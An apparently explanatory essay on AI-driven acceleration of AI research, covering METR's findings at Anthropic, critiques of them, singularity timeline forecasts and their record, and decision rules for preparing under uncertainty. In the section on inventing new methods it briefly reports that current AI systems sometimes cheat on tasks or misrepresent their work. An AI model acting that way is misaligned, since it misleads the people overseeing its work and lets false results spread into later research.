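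The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The figure is also less reliable because the best models score near the maximum on more and more of the tests.

There is less public evidence for METR's explanation of the speedup than for the speedup's size. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to AI but calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and it thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

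Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, diminishing returns are not yet severe. But outsiders have to trust METR on this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to METR, Anthropic justified its redactions by saying that publication could help other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions cover the part that matters most for r.

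The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, is another possible explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and traced it to these models. But OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes more than a year of them. Their arrival therefore explains the earlier acceleration better than the one since October 2025.

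### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. AI improves through larger training runs as well as better software. If training runs grow at their usual rate, software has to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally, researchers have to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that researchers would need about a tenfold speedup today.

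Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speedup is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. A tenfold speedup here is therefore different from having ten times as many staff. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure.

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but later changed position. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which employees clicked on emoji in a chat program. A simple calculation suggests how extreme such numbers are. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45. If AI makes researchers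 seven times faster, progress speeds up by a factor of 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Losing 91% of the computing power for experiments would slow progress about as much as losing the AI. So anyone who believes in the sevenfold speedup should think that Anthropic would rather give up nine-tenths of that computing power than stop using its best models. Tadepalli calculates that, on the same assumption, Anthropic should also prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing the models.

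When OpenAI asked its researchers about trades like these, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. In the same model, that implies a speedup of about 1.3 times, which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli expects that the true effect was only slightly larger.

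The polls deserve this suspicion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The OpenAI figure, however, may be too low for this purpose, because it compares the newest AI with GPT-5.2 and leaves out what GPT-5.2 had already added. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less from AI than Anthropic's do.

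Tadepalli next objects that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers get faster also has a strong reason to give them more chips, since they can test more ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that such an increase would bring AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

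This is an inference from what Anthropic had reason to do, not a measurement of what it did. And if AI was the reason for moving the chips, some of the doubling could still be attributed to AI. But a company eventually runs out of chips it can move from other work to experiments. If much of the doubling came from such a move, it is weaker evidence about whether better software alone could keep the acceleration going.

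Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, whose public models have caught up with its competitors' although its results on automating research look weaker than those METR describes at Anthropic. If AI assistance were already decisive, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. This is weak evidence, because the companies' best models are unreleased and Google has many other advantages.

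### From automated research to superintelligence

Tadepalli also objects that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon often treat the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence as more of the same work. Many people who expect it later think this step depends on something else, such as data from fields outside AI research, so a faster pace at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds.

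The growth law has the same gap, because when A measures efficiency, the equation describes growth in the number of researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". Twenty million copies of a good AI researcher might improve AI very quickly and still know little about running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Ord considers the model a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful. This seems right if chips and clever methods are enough to make AI more intelligent. If it also takes years of experience in the outside world, more efficient software would help much less.

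### Can AI invent new methods?

A closed loop needs AI that can find new methods without help, and there are a few early signs of it. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that, working by themselves, found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. Another automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference, although workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. One problem and one workshop paper don't show that AI can keep finding methods good enough to improve the best models.

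Chan and colleagues note that today's systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. This wastes a reviewer's time when people are in charge, but in a fully automated loop, the next round of research might build on the false result.

METR could find that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, even though AI still contributed little on its own to the most important parts of training. AI can speed up a company a great deal by writing code and running tests while people supply the ideas, and Narayanan expects the work to stay divided this way. But if people's ideas become the slow part, faster coding eventually adds little, and the growth law for full automation doesn't apply. Nobody knows whether this division of work will last. The models in *TasteVal* got better at choosing experiments every few months, even though none of their submissions contained a new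 component.

In a study published in 2026, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to progress from helping with code and mathematics to developing AI by itself, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers see evidence that outsiders don't, as METR's redactions show, but they also have careers and shares that depend on fast progress. The interviews took place before the acceleration that METR reported, so some of the researchers may since have changed their minds.

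### What would settle r

Most of the data needed to estimate r better exist only inside the companies, so Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report them. The first step is to measure A better. Companies could record how much the costs of training and running a model of a given ability fall each year. Existing estimates use only the cost of training.

Companies would also have to record what they put into research. Chan and colleagues ask for a breakdown of research spending into people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. With those figures, economists could start to separate the effect of more or better researchers from the effect of more chips. Periods in which only one of the two grew would help most. A company could create these conditions by giving several teams the same chips but different amounts of AI help. It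 could also check how often results from small experiments hold up in large training runs, which would show whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

The most direct test would be for the company to keep its stock of chips fixed once AI had taken over nearly all the research, and time each doubling of software quality. Successive doublings of 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months would suggest an r of about 1.39, while 4.5, 5.4 and 6.6 months would suggest about 0.73. Three doublings might be enough to tell these cases apart if the measurements were good. But in the faster case they would take less than eleven months, and by then AI research would be going more than twice as fast as when the test began.

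## How well the date can be forecast

The growth law counts time from the day AI takes over all the research, so anyone who wants a calendar date also has to forecast that day. People have made such forecasts since the 1960s, and some of the dates they predicted have passed. A few groups publish new forecasts often enough that outsiders can see how their views change.

### Dates that have come due

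In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, have not yet passed.

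The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and extended the trend in computer speed until a machine could match it. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record compared with other predictions at the time. But Kurzweil and Legg, writing in about 2000, gave dates in the late 2020s, which are only beginning. Their dates agree with today's forecasts but have not yet been tested, and if today's forecasters are wrong, Kurzweil and Legg probably are too.

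The most exact date came from the 1960 population model that Thorstad cites. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and the prediction was wrong. The curve is the growth law with e equal to 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Although it fitted the past data very well, it began to fail within about a decade, when population growth passed its peak. So even a very good fit to this kind of curve gives little warning of when growth will stop following it.

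These forecasts are famous partly because they were bold. In a 2012 study, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a much larger collection, including 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

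Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict the technology they hope for will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They compared the predicted dates with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such pattern. This removes one reason for dismissing forecasters as wishful thinkers, but it doesn't make their forecasts any more accurate.

A forecast of "about twenty years" is suspicious because people have often given it regardless of the evidence. This objection is weaker against the forecasts now in dispute, many of which put the decisive step one to ten years away and use measurements that nobody had in 2012.

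### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. According to Hadshar, 80 of them took part along with 89 experts, and they had to argue for their predictions over four months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's system then scored 35 of the 42 points at the 2025 Olympiad, which was enough for a gold medal.

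A single event given a 2.3% chance could happen by bad luck, but AI researchers made a larger mistake about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer, Todd reports, was about 2054, almost thirty years away. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

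Todd gives two reasons why he forecast too little progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate, so he often chose a number halfway between. He also misread low benchmark scores. On a hard benchmark, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small rise in a low score may mean that a large one is coming. This misreading is easier to correct than the habit of averaging the old and new trends, which is a sensible precaution but makes forecasts too low when the acceleration is real.

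Forecasters have done better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people, most of whom followed AI closely:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
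| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030. Their one-year forecasts were about as accurate as those of the forecasters who expected it later, so a good record of predicting next year's scores is almost no help in judging who is right about the date. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil disagree more about what high scores would mean than about how fast scores will rise. Erdil could predict every number in the table correctly and still expect AI to take decades to do whole jobs.

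Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of change. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. Todd adds that anyone who took an AI company head's "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done fairly well.

### What the surveys measure

The December 2024 survey was the latest in a series by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2047 when the question was about machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 when it was about machines that could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply.

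These answers are hard to reconcile, since occupations are made of tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the 69-year gap by saying that automating all occupations also requires companies to put the machines to work. But the question required only that such machines "could be built". Respondents may have read more into it, or "occupation" may have made them think of nurses and judges while "task" made them think of something a computer does. Either way, many of them can't have had a settled view of when AI would match people.

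The wording of the question affects the forecast, even when the milestone stays the same. AI Impacts asked some people for the probability that AI would reach a milestone by a given year, and others for the year by which that probability would reach a given level. Someone with a definite timeline would give matching answers to both, but Sarma and colleagues report that the choice of question can move the median by ten to fifteen years, at least half of the two-decade window.

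Analysts calculate the published medians from each respondent's answers, which are three pairs of a year and a probability. They have to fit a curve to each person's points and then combine the curves, and both steps take judgment (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

The surveys show that forecasts have moved earlier. The 2023 median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the 2022 median, and the median for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues find the same trend in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, and they think the agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. It does, but less than it would if the methods were fully independent, because the people who answer surveys, bet on markets and build models all react to the same new AI systems.

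Clear definitions don't make forecasters agree either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that answered questions about AI in spring 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on scoring such predictions (Lee, 2026), reports that AGI, as defined for the panel, must outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date was 2050. The AI Futures Project's milestone, matching top experts at virtually every mental task, sounds at least as demanding, yet its forecasters expect it more than a decade sooner.

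Lee contrasts the panel with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions, and of last year's ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But this one seems hard to grade, because AGI has already arrived by some definitions and may be decades away by the panel's.

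### A group that keeps changing its dates

The AI Futures Project publishes definitions, probabilities and reasons, and does so several times a year. Its record is therefore the best one available for finding out what a careful forecast is worth. These are its two best-known forecasters' median dates for AI that matches top experts:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
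| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasting model, and its median date for automated coding moved three to five years later. The group reported that rebuilding the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. Much of the shift came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding is fully automated.

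In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier, this time mostly because of evidence. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's newer results, and Lifland chose 4.5. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That second change, a judgment about one model, brings the date about six months closer by itself at four months per doubling.

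*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that by August, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that it would come between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They nearly agreed on how soon automated coding could come, but the late ends of their ranges were forty years apart. Three methods, based on time horizons, the speedup of programmers, and company revenue, gave similar medians, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging.

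Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic overturned the forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret the report to mean that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. (If AI accounts for 80% of one doubling, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All six forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028.

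The new dates rest on several calculations. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027, counting only the simulated futures that match METR's figure. Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Tadepalli is right that chips explain much of the acceleration, most of the dates would move later together.

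Keeping only the futures that match the observed result is also risky when the model assigned that result a probability below 4%. Those futures may contain the true explanation for the speedup, or the model may be wrong in some other way and they match by accident. In the second case, their next prediction deserves little trust. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

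The group also scores its scenario *AI 2027*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and by August the group put it at 70% to 90%. By November the group thought AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

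Some of that scoring depends on choices made afterwards, such as which version of the forecast to measure against. The group's original graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace the model actually implied.

### Learning or noise

Forecasters should change their dates when new evidence warrants it, though newspapers tend to treat a changed forecast as a failed one. Forecasts are better judged by whether anyone could have predicted the direction of the change. Forecasters who know that next year they will expect AI sooner than they do now should already expect it sooner.

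The early forecasts look poor because they kept moving in the same direction, toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by the end of 2022, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, in five successive steps. Lifland says he started so late partly because he assumed people who work on AI are biased toward early dates. A string of surprising discoveries could produce the same pattern, but both men more likely gave each new piece of evidence too little weight.

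Since April 2025 the dates have moved in both directions, which is healthier than moving in only one. Some of the movement still looks like noise. The December model moved the dates later largely because it assumed less speedup from AI, and eleven months later the size of that speedup surprised the group. Kokotajlo's forecast has now moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back. Over that time he has learned little about the date, though he has learned a good deal about the model.

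Even a good model should see a result with a 4% chance about one time in 25, so one such result doesn't prove the model is bad. Suppose that in August someone gave a 10% chance that the model was seriously wrong, and a 30% chance of a speedup this large if it was. After seeing METR's report, they should raise the 10% to about 45%. They should raise it less if they doubt the report, since the speedup is much less surprising at the low end of METR's own range.

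I think the general shift toward earlier dates reflects learning, because many groups have made it and AI has beaten most predictions since 2022. But a median that can move by two years in a few months isn't accurate to within two years. Anyone who plans around the exact date is relying on the noisiest part of the forecast. This noise matters less for the two-decade question, because every median in the table falls before 2036.

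### What a perfect forecaster could know

Li and colleagues show that forecasters couldn't name the date even if they had the right model and knew every number in it. They replace the smooth progress in the growth law with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement raises the quality of the software by the same percentage, and the better the software is, the sooner the next one tends to come. Whether the loop runs away still depends only on whether r is above 1, but the randomness turns the single blow-up date into a range of possible dates.

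The range is wider if progress comes from a few large improvements than from many small ones. Suppose each improvement doubles the quality of the software, and the first takes 4.5 months on average. With Chan and colleagues' central values, the shrinking waits add up to 19 months on average. But each wait is random, and one unusually long wait near the beginning, when waits are longest, can add many months to the total. If progress consists of hundreds of small improvements instead, the unusually short and long waits mostly cancel out.

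The table gives the results in months from the start of full automation. The last two columns concern an observer trying to tell whether progress is accelerating at all.

| Each improvement raises quality by | Average time to blow-up | 90% range | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
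| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

As the date gets closer, the forecast improves in absolute terms but not relative to the time left, because after each improvement the process is the same as before, only faster. In the case of doublings, the average time left at the start is 19 months, with a standard deviation of 7 months. After four doublings, the average is 6.4 months and the standard deviation is 2.4. The standard deviation is about 37% of the average time left in both cases, and it stays at that proportion until the end. This holds for forecasters who already know r. Real forecasters could still learn about r along the way, which would reduce a different part of their uncertainty.

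Even these perfect forecasters would keep revising their date. Each day they wait for an improvement, the expected date moves a day later. When the first doubling arrives, it moves 4.5 months earlier. Good forecasts in this model therefore move in both directions, but that doesn't justify a change of several years that came from rebuilding the model.

The last two columns of the table describe a test that Li and colleagues made as easy as they could. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting pace, and knows exactly how fast progress would speed up if r were 1.386. The observer only has to tell this acceleration from steady progress, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement is a doubling, that takes nine improvements. By then, progress is about ten times as fast as at the start, and on average less than two months are left.

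Timing a few doublings on a fixed stock of chips would therefore determine r quickly only if progress comes in small steps. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which together amount to less than two doublings. An observer who doesn't know the starting pace would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this.

In practice, observers can't count improvements neatly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Someone counting the manuscripts as new ideas would have to decide which were correct, which were important, and which were parts of the same result.

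### How early a response has to start

The same model gives a deadline for starting any measure that takes a known time to put in place. Suppose a government needs twelve months to set up inspections of AI companies and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the blow-up date. If improvements come as doublings, there is a 95% chance that the time left is at least 2.148 times the current expected doubling time. So the government has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 12 ÷ 2.148, or about 5.6 months.

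Chan and colleagues start with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months. At that value, a government that began the measure on the first day of full automation could not be 95% confident of finishing in time, and would have a 14% chance of missing the date. The longest measure that would meet the 95% standard from that day takes 9.7 months, and anything slower has to begin before AI takes over the research. A three-month measure could wait until the expected doubling time had fallen to 1.4 months, while a two-year measure would have to begin when the doubling time was still at least 11.2 months.

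These deadlines overstate the time available, because institutions would lose track of events some time before the blow-up date. Still, a government that tracked the doubling time would know more about its deadline than one that had picked a year. The deadline would move later if progress slowed and earlier if it sped up, and officials would see the change without waiting for a new forecast.

The model leaves out the time it takes to put an improvement to use. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay removes the date at which the model reaches infinity, much as Ord's minimum generation time does. Growth can still be enormous. With a three-month delay, the number of doublings so far would double about every 6.4 months, so there would still be a date by which institutions could no longer keep up.

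The date also depends on what people decide. If a company permanently assigned half of its automated researchers to work that doesn't improve AI's abilities, such as safety, the smooth version of the growth law would reach infinity after about 44 months instead of 16.7. A fixed share like this delays the blow-up but doesn't prevent it. For growth to become steadily exponential instead, the share would have to keep rising, to 47% once the software was ten times better than at the start and to 85% once it was a thousand times better. Forecasting the date therefore partly means forecasting company policy and regulation, which can't be inferred from a trend in test scores.

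### More doubt about whether than about when

Nobody knows r. To see how this affects the date, Li and colleagues used a probability distribution for r that matches one of the published ranges, 0.727 to 2.094. This gives a 74.3% probability that r is above 1 and the loop runs away. If it does, the median time to the blow-up date is 17.3 months, with a 7.4% chance that it takes more than ten years.

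Multiplying these gives the chance that the loop runs away within ten years of full automation: 0.743 × 0.926, or about 0.69. For twenty years, Li and colleagues' formula for long waits gives about a 3.6% chance of a longer wait, so the result is 0.743 × 0.964, or about 0.72, only three percentage points higher. Of the remaining 28%, almost 26 points are the chance that the loop never runs away, and fewer than 3 are the chance that it does so after more than twenty years.

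The long waits come from values of r just above 1. If e is 0.01, each doubling takes only slightly less time than the last, and reaching the blow-up date takes about 54 years. Values of r even closer to 1 take centuries. These cases are rare but so long that the average waiting time is infinite, even though the median is under a year and a half. The expected date is therefore useless in this model, but the median and the chance of blow-up by a given year still make sense.

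Li and colleagues state that their figures "are not empirical forecasts of AI development". The calculation depends on a spread for r that nobody has shown to be right. It also treats r as constant and leaves out shortages of chips and data, as well as the limits that must eventually stop the growth. The estimate of λ behind the published range may well be too high, and if it is, a good part of the 0.743 belongs with the cases in which the loop never runs away. So 0.72 isn't the probability of a singularity by 2046, even assuming that AI takes over all the research tomorrow.

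The calculation is more useful for comparing doubt about when full automation will come with doubt about the value of r. If full automation doesn't come until the end of 2041, with five years of the window left, the model still gives about a 63% chance of a blow-up by the end of 2046. That fifteen-year wait lowers the probability by only nine points, whereas learning that r is below 1 would lower it to zero.

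## Whether uncertainty is reason enough to prepare

Someone who can't say whether a singularity will come by 2046 still has to decide what to do in the meantime. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and many writers on AI think the same reasoning applies here. It works well for cheap measures that can do little harm but much less well for drastic ones, and people often use it to defend both at once.

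### The argument in four steps

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give an intelligence explosion better than even odds of happening this century, and think it could easily start within ten years. Their case for preparing needs only a probability too large to ignore, and even Erdil, a skeptic of fast timelines, gives about a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029. Geoffrey Hinton has said that a reasonable figure to give governments would be a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, and in April 2024 he put the risk above 50%, according to Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*. Hinton's figures are too far apart to be precise, but both are too large to ignore.

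The stakes are also large. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. The United States would start the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. An intelligence explosion could therefore be dangerous even if every AI did what its owners wanted, because people would have to decide what to do about new weapons, or who controls the AI, before they had time to think it through.

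The argument's next premise is that some preparation takes little money or effort. A company can promise to adopt a safety measure if tests reveal a dangerous ability, and until then it has to do little more than run the tests. Governments can agree in advance on what would count as the start of an explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. They can also let civil servants in sensitive jobs use the best models, so that those workers have some practice before they need it.

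Finally, waiting for strong evidence could leave too little time to act, but acting early may mean relying on weak evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the evidence dilemma, a term from the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025. They compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. In some versions of Li and colleagues' model, an observer who detects the acceleration has less than two months left, while a treaty can take years to negotiate.

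Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, draws on the same idea in his *TIME* essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, reflects his view that several basic disputes about AI are unresolved and will stay that way until it is too late to change course. In an interview that Tom Reed wrote up, he accepts that superintelligence may be ten or twenty years away but still wants a slowdown now.

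Irving's point about unresolved disputes holds even if the 50% figure is far too high. But he concludes that companies should pause AI development, which would require considerable sacrifice. Ord argues similarly in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He finds an explosion credible but not certain, and considers this reason enough to prepare now, with measures that include a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable deal between the United States and China. "Preparing" can mean anything from training civil servants to banning a technology. The premise that preparing requires little sacrifice is true of the training but not of the ban, so the ban needs a further argument.

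### A worked example

Suppose a government can prepare for a singularity at a cost of 1 unit. If no singularity comes by 2046, the unit is wasted. If one comes, it causes a loss of 1,000 units, and the preparation cuts that loss by 1%, or 10 units. With a probability p of a singularity, the expected gain from preparing is

10p − 1

which is positive when p is above 10%. The official in charge, Gina, doesn't have to think a singularity likely. At 15% she expects it not to happen, and she should still prepare.

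This result depends as much on the 1% cut in the loss as on the probability. If the preparation cut the loss by 5%, it would be worth doing at any probability above 2%. If it cut the loss by 0.1%, it would break even only if a singularity were certain. People argue at length about the probability, but nobody knows the effect of most preparations to within a factor of ten either. Experiments or drills could probably reveal more about the effect than about the date.

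Suppose Gina has an imprecise credence, from 2% to 40%. The expected gain from preparing is −0.8 at 2% and +3 at 40%. Because the gain is negative in part of her range and positive in the rest, expected value alone can't settle whether she should prepare. Using the midpoint would give her an answer, but her evidence doesn't support that number.

Two older rules avoid the problem by ignoring probabilities. Under maximin, she chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Her worst outcome is a loss of 991 if she prepares and 1,000 if she doesn't, so she should prepare. Under minimax regret, she works out how much worse off each option could leave her than the choice she would have made with hindsight, and picks the option where that difference is smallest. It is 1 if she prepares and nothing happens, and 9 if she doesn't prepare and a singularity comes, so she should again prepare.

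Both rules would give the same answer even if the chance of a singularity were one in a billion. The argument that preparation guards against the worst case would also justify preparing for an alien invasion, so people who make it still need a reason to treat a singularity differently.

### When preparation can do harm

In the example so far, preparation can at worst waste one unit. Many real measures can do more damage. A measure that slows AI might delay useful medicines, adding a loss of, say, 10 units if no singularity comes. A measure might also increase the loss it was meant to reduce. Suppose it has a three-in-four chance of cutting that loss by 1% and a one-in-four chance of raising it by 1%.

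| Kind of measure | Expected gain at 2% | Expected gain at 40% | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.8 | +3.0 | prepare | prepare |
| Costs 10 more if no singularity comes | −10.6 | −3.0 | prepare | don't |
| May backfire | −0.9 | +1.0 | don't | don't |

Maximin still recommends the measure that delays medicines, although anyone with a credence in Gina's range would expect it to do more harm than good. It rejects the measure that may backfire, although someone with a credence of 40% would expect that measure to help. The two rules therefore agreed in the harmless case only by luck, and neither is safe to use alone.

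The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a better version of maximin in 1989. Under their rule, Gina works out each option's expected value at every credence in her range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. A singularity is so harmful in this example that every option's expected value is lowest at 40%, so she uses that column to choose. She takes the harmless measure and the one that may backfire, and rejects the one that delays medicines.

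The problem with this rule is that her highest estimate then decides every question. The measure that delays medicines has a positive expected gain at any probability above 55%. If Gina forgot some of what she knew, and her range widened to between 2% and 60%, she would have to adopt the measure under this rule. It seems wrong for ignorance alone to justify a more harmful policy.

Gina can avoid most of these difficulties by looking for measures that do well across her whole range. The harmless measure would break even at 2% if it cost a fifth as much. For anything expensive or risky, she still has to ask how likely a singularity is and whether the measure works.

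### Very small probabilities

A large enough stake can outweigh any probability above zero, which makes some people distrust the calculation. In Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But if Pascal gives him even one chance in a quadrillion of telling the truth, a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days is worth 1,000 happy days on average, and Pascal should apparently hand it over. A critic might say that anyone who talks about the end of the world is using the same trick.

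In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed avoiding this problem by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. People disagree about the threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, which such a man doesn't worry about. That is a high threshold, but Gina's lowest credence is 200 times higher.

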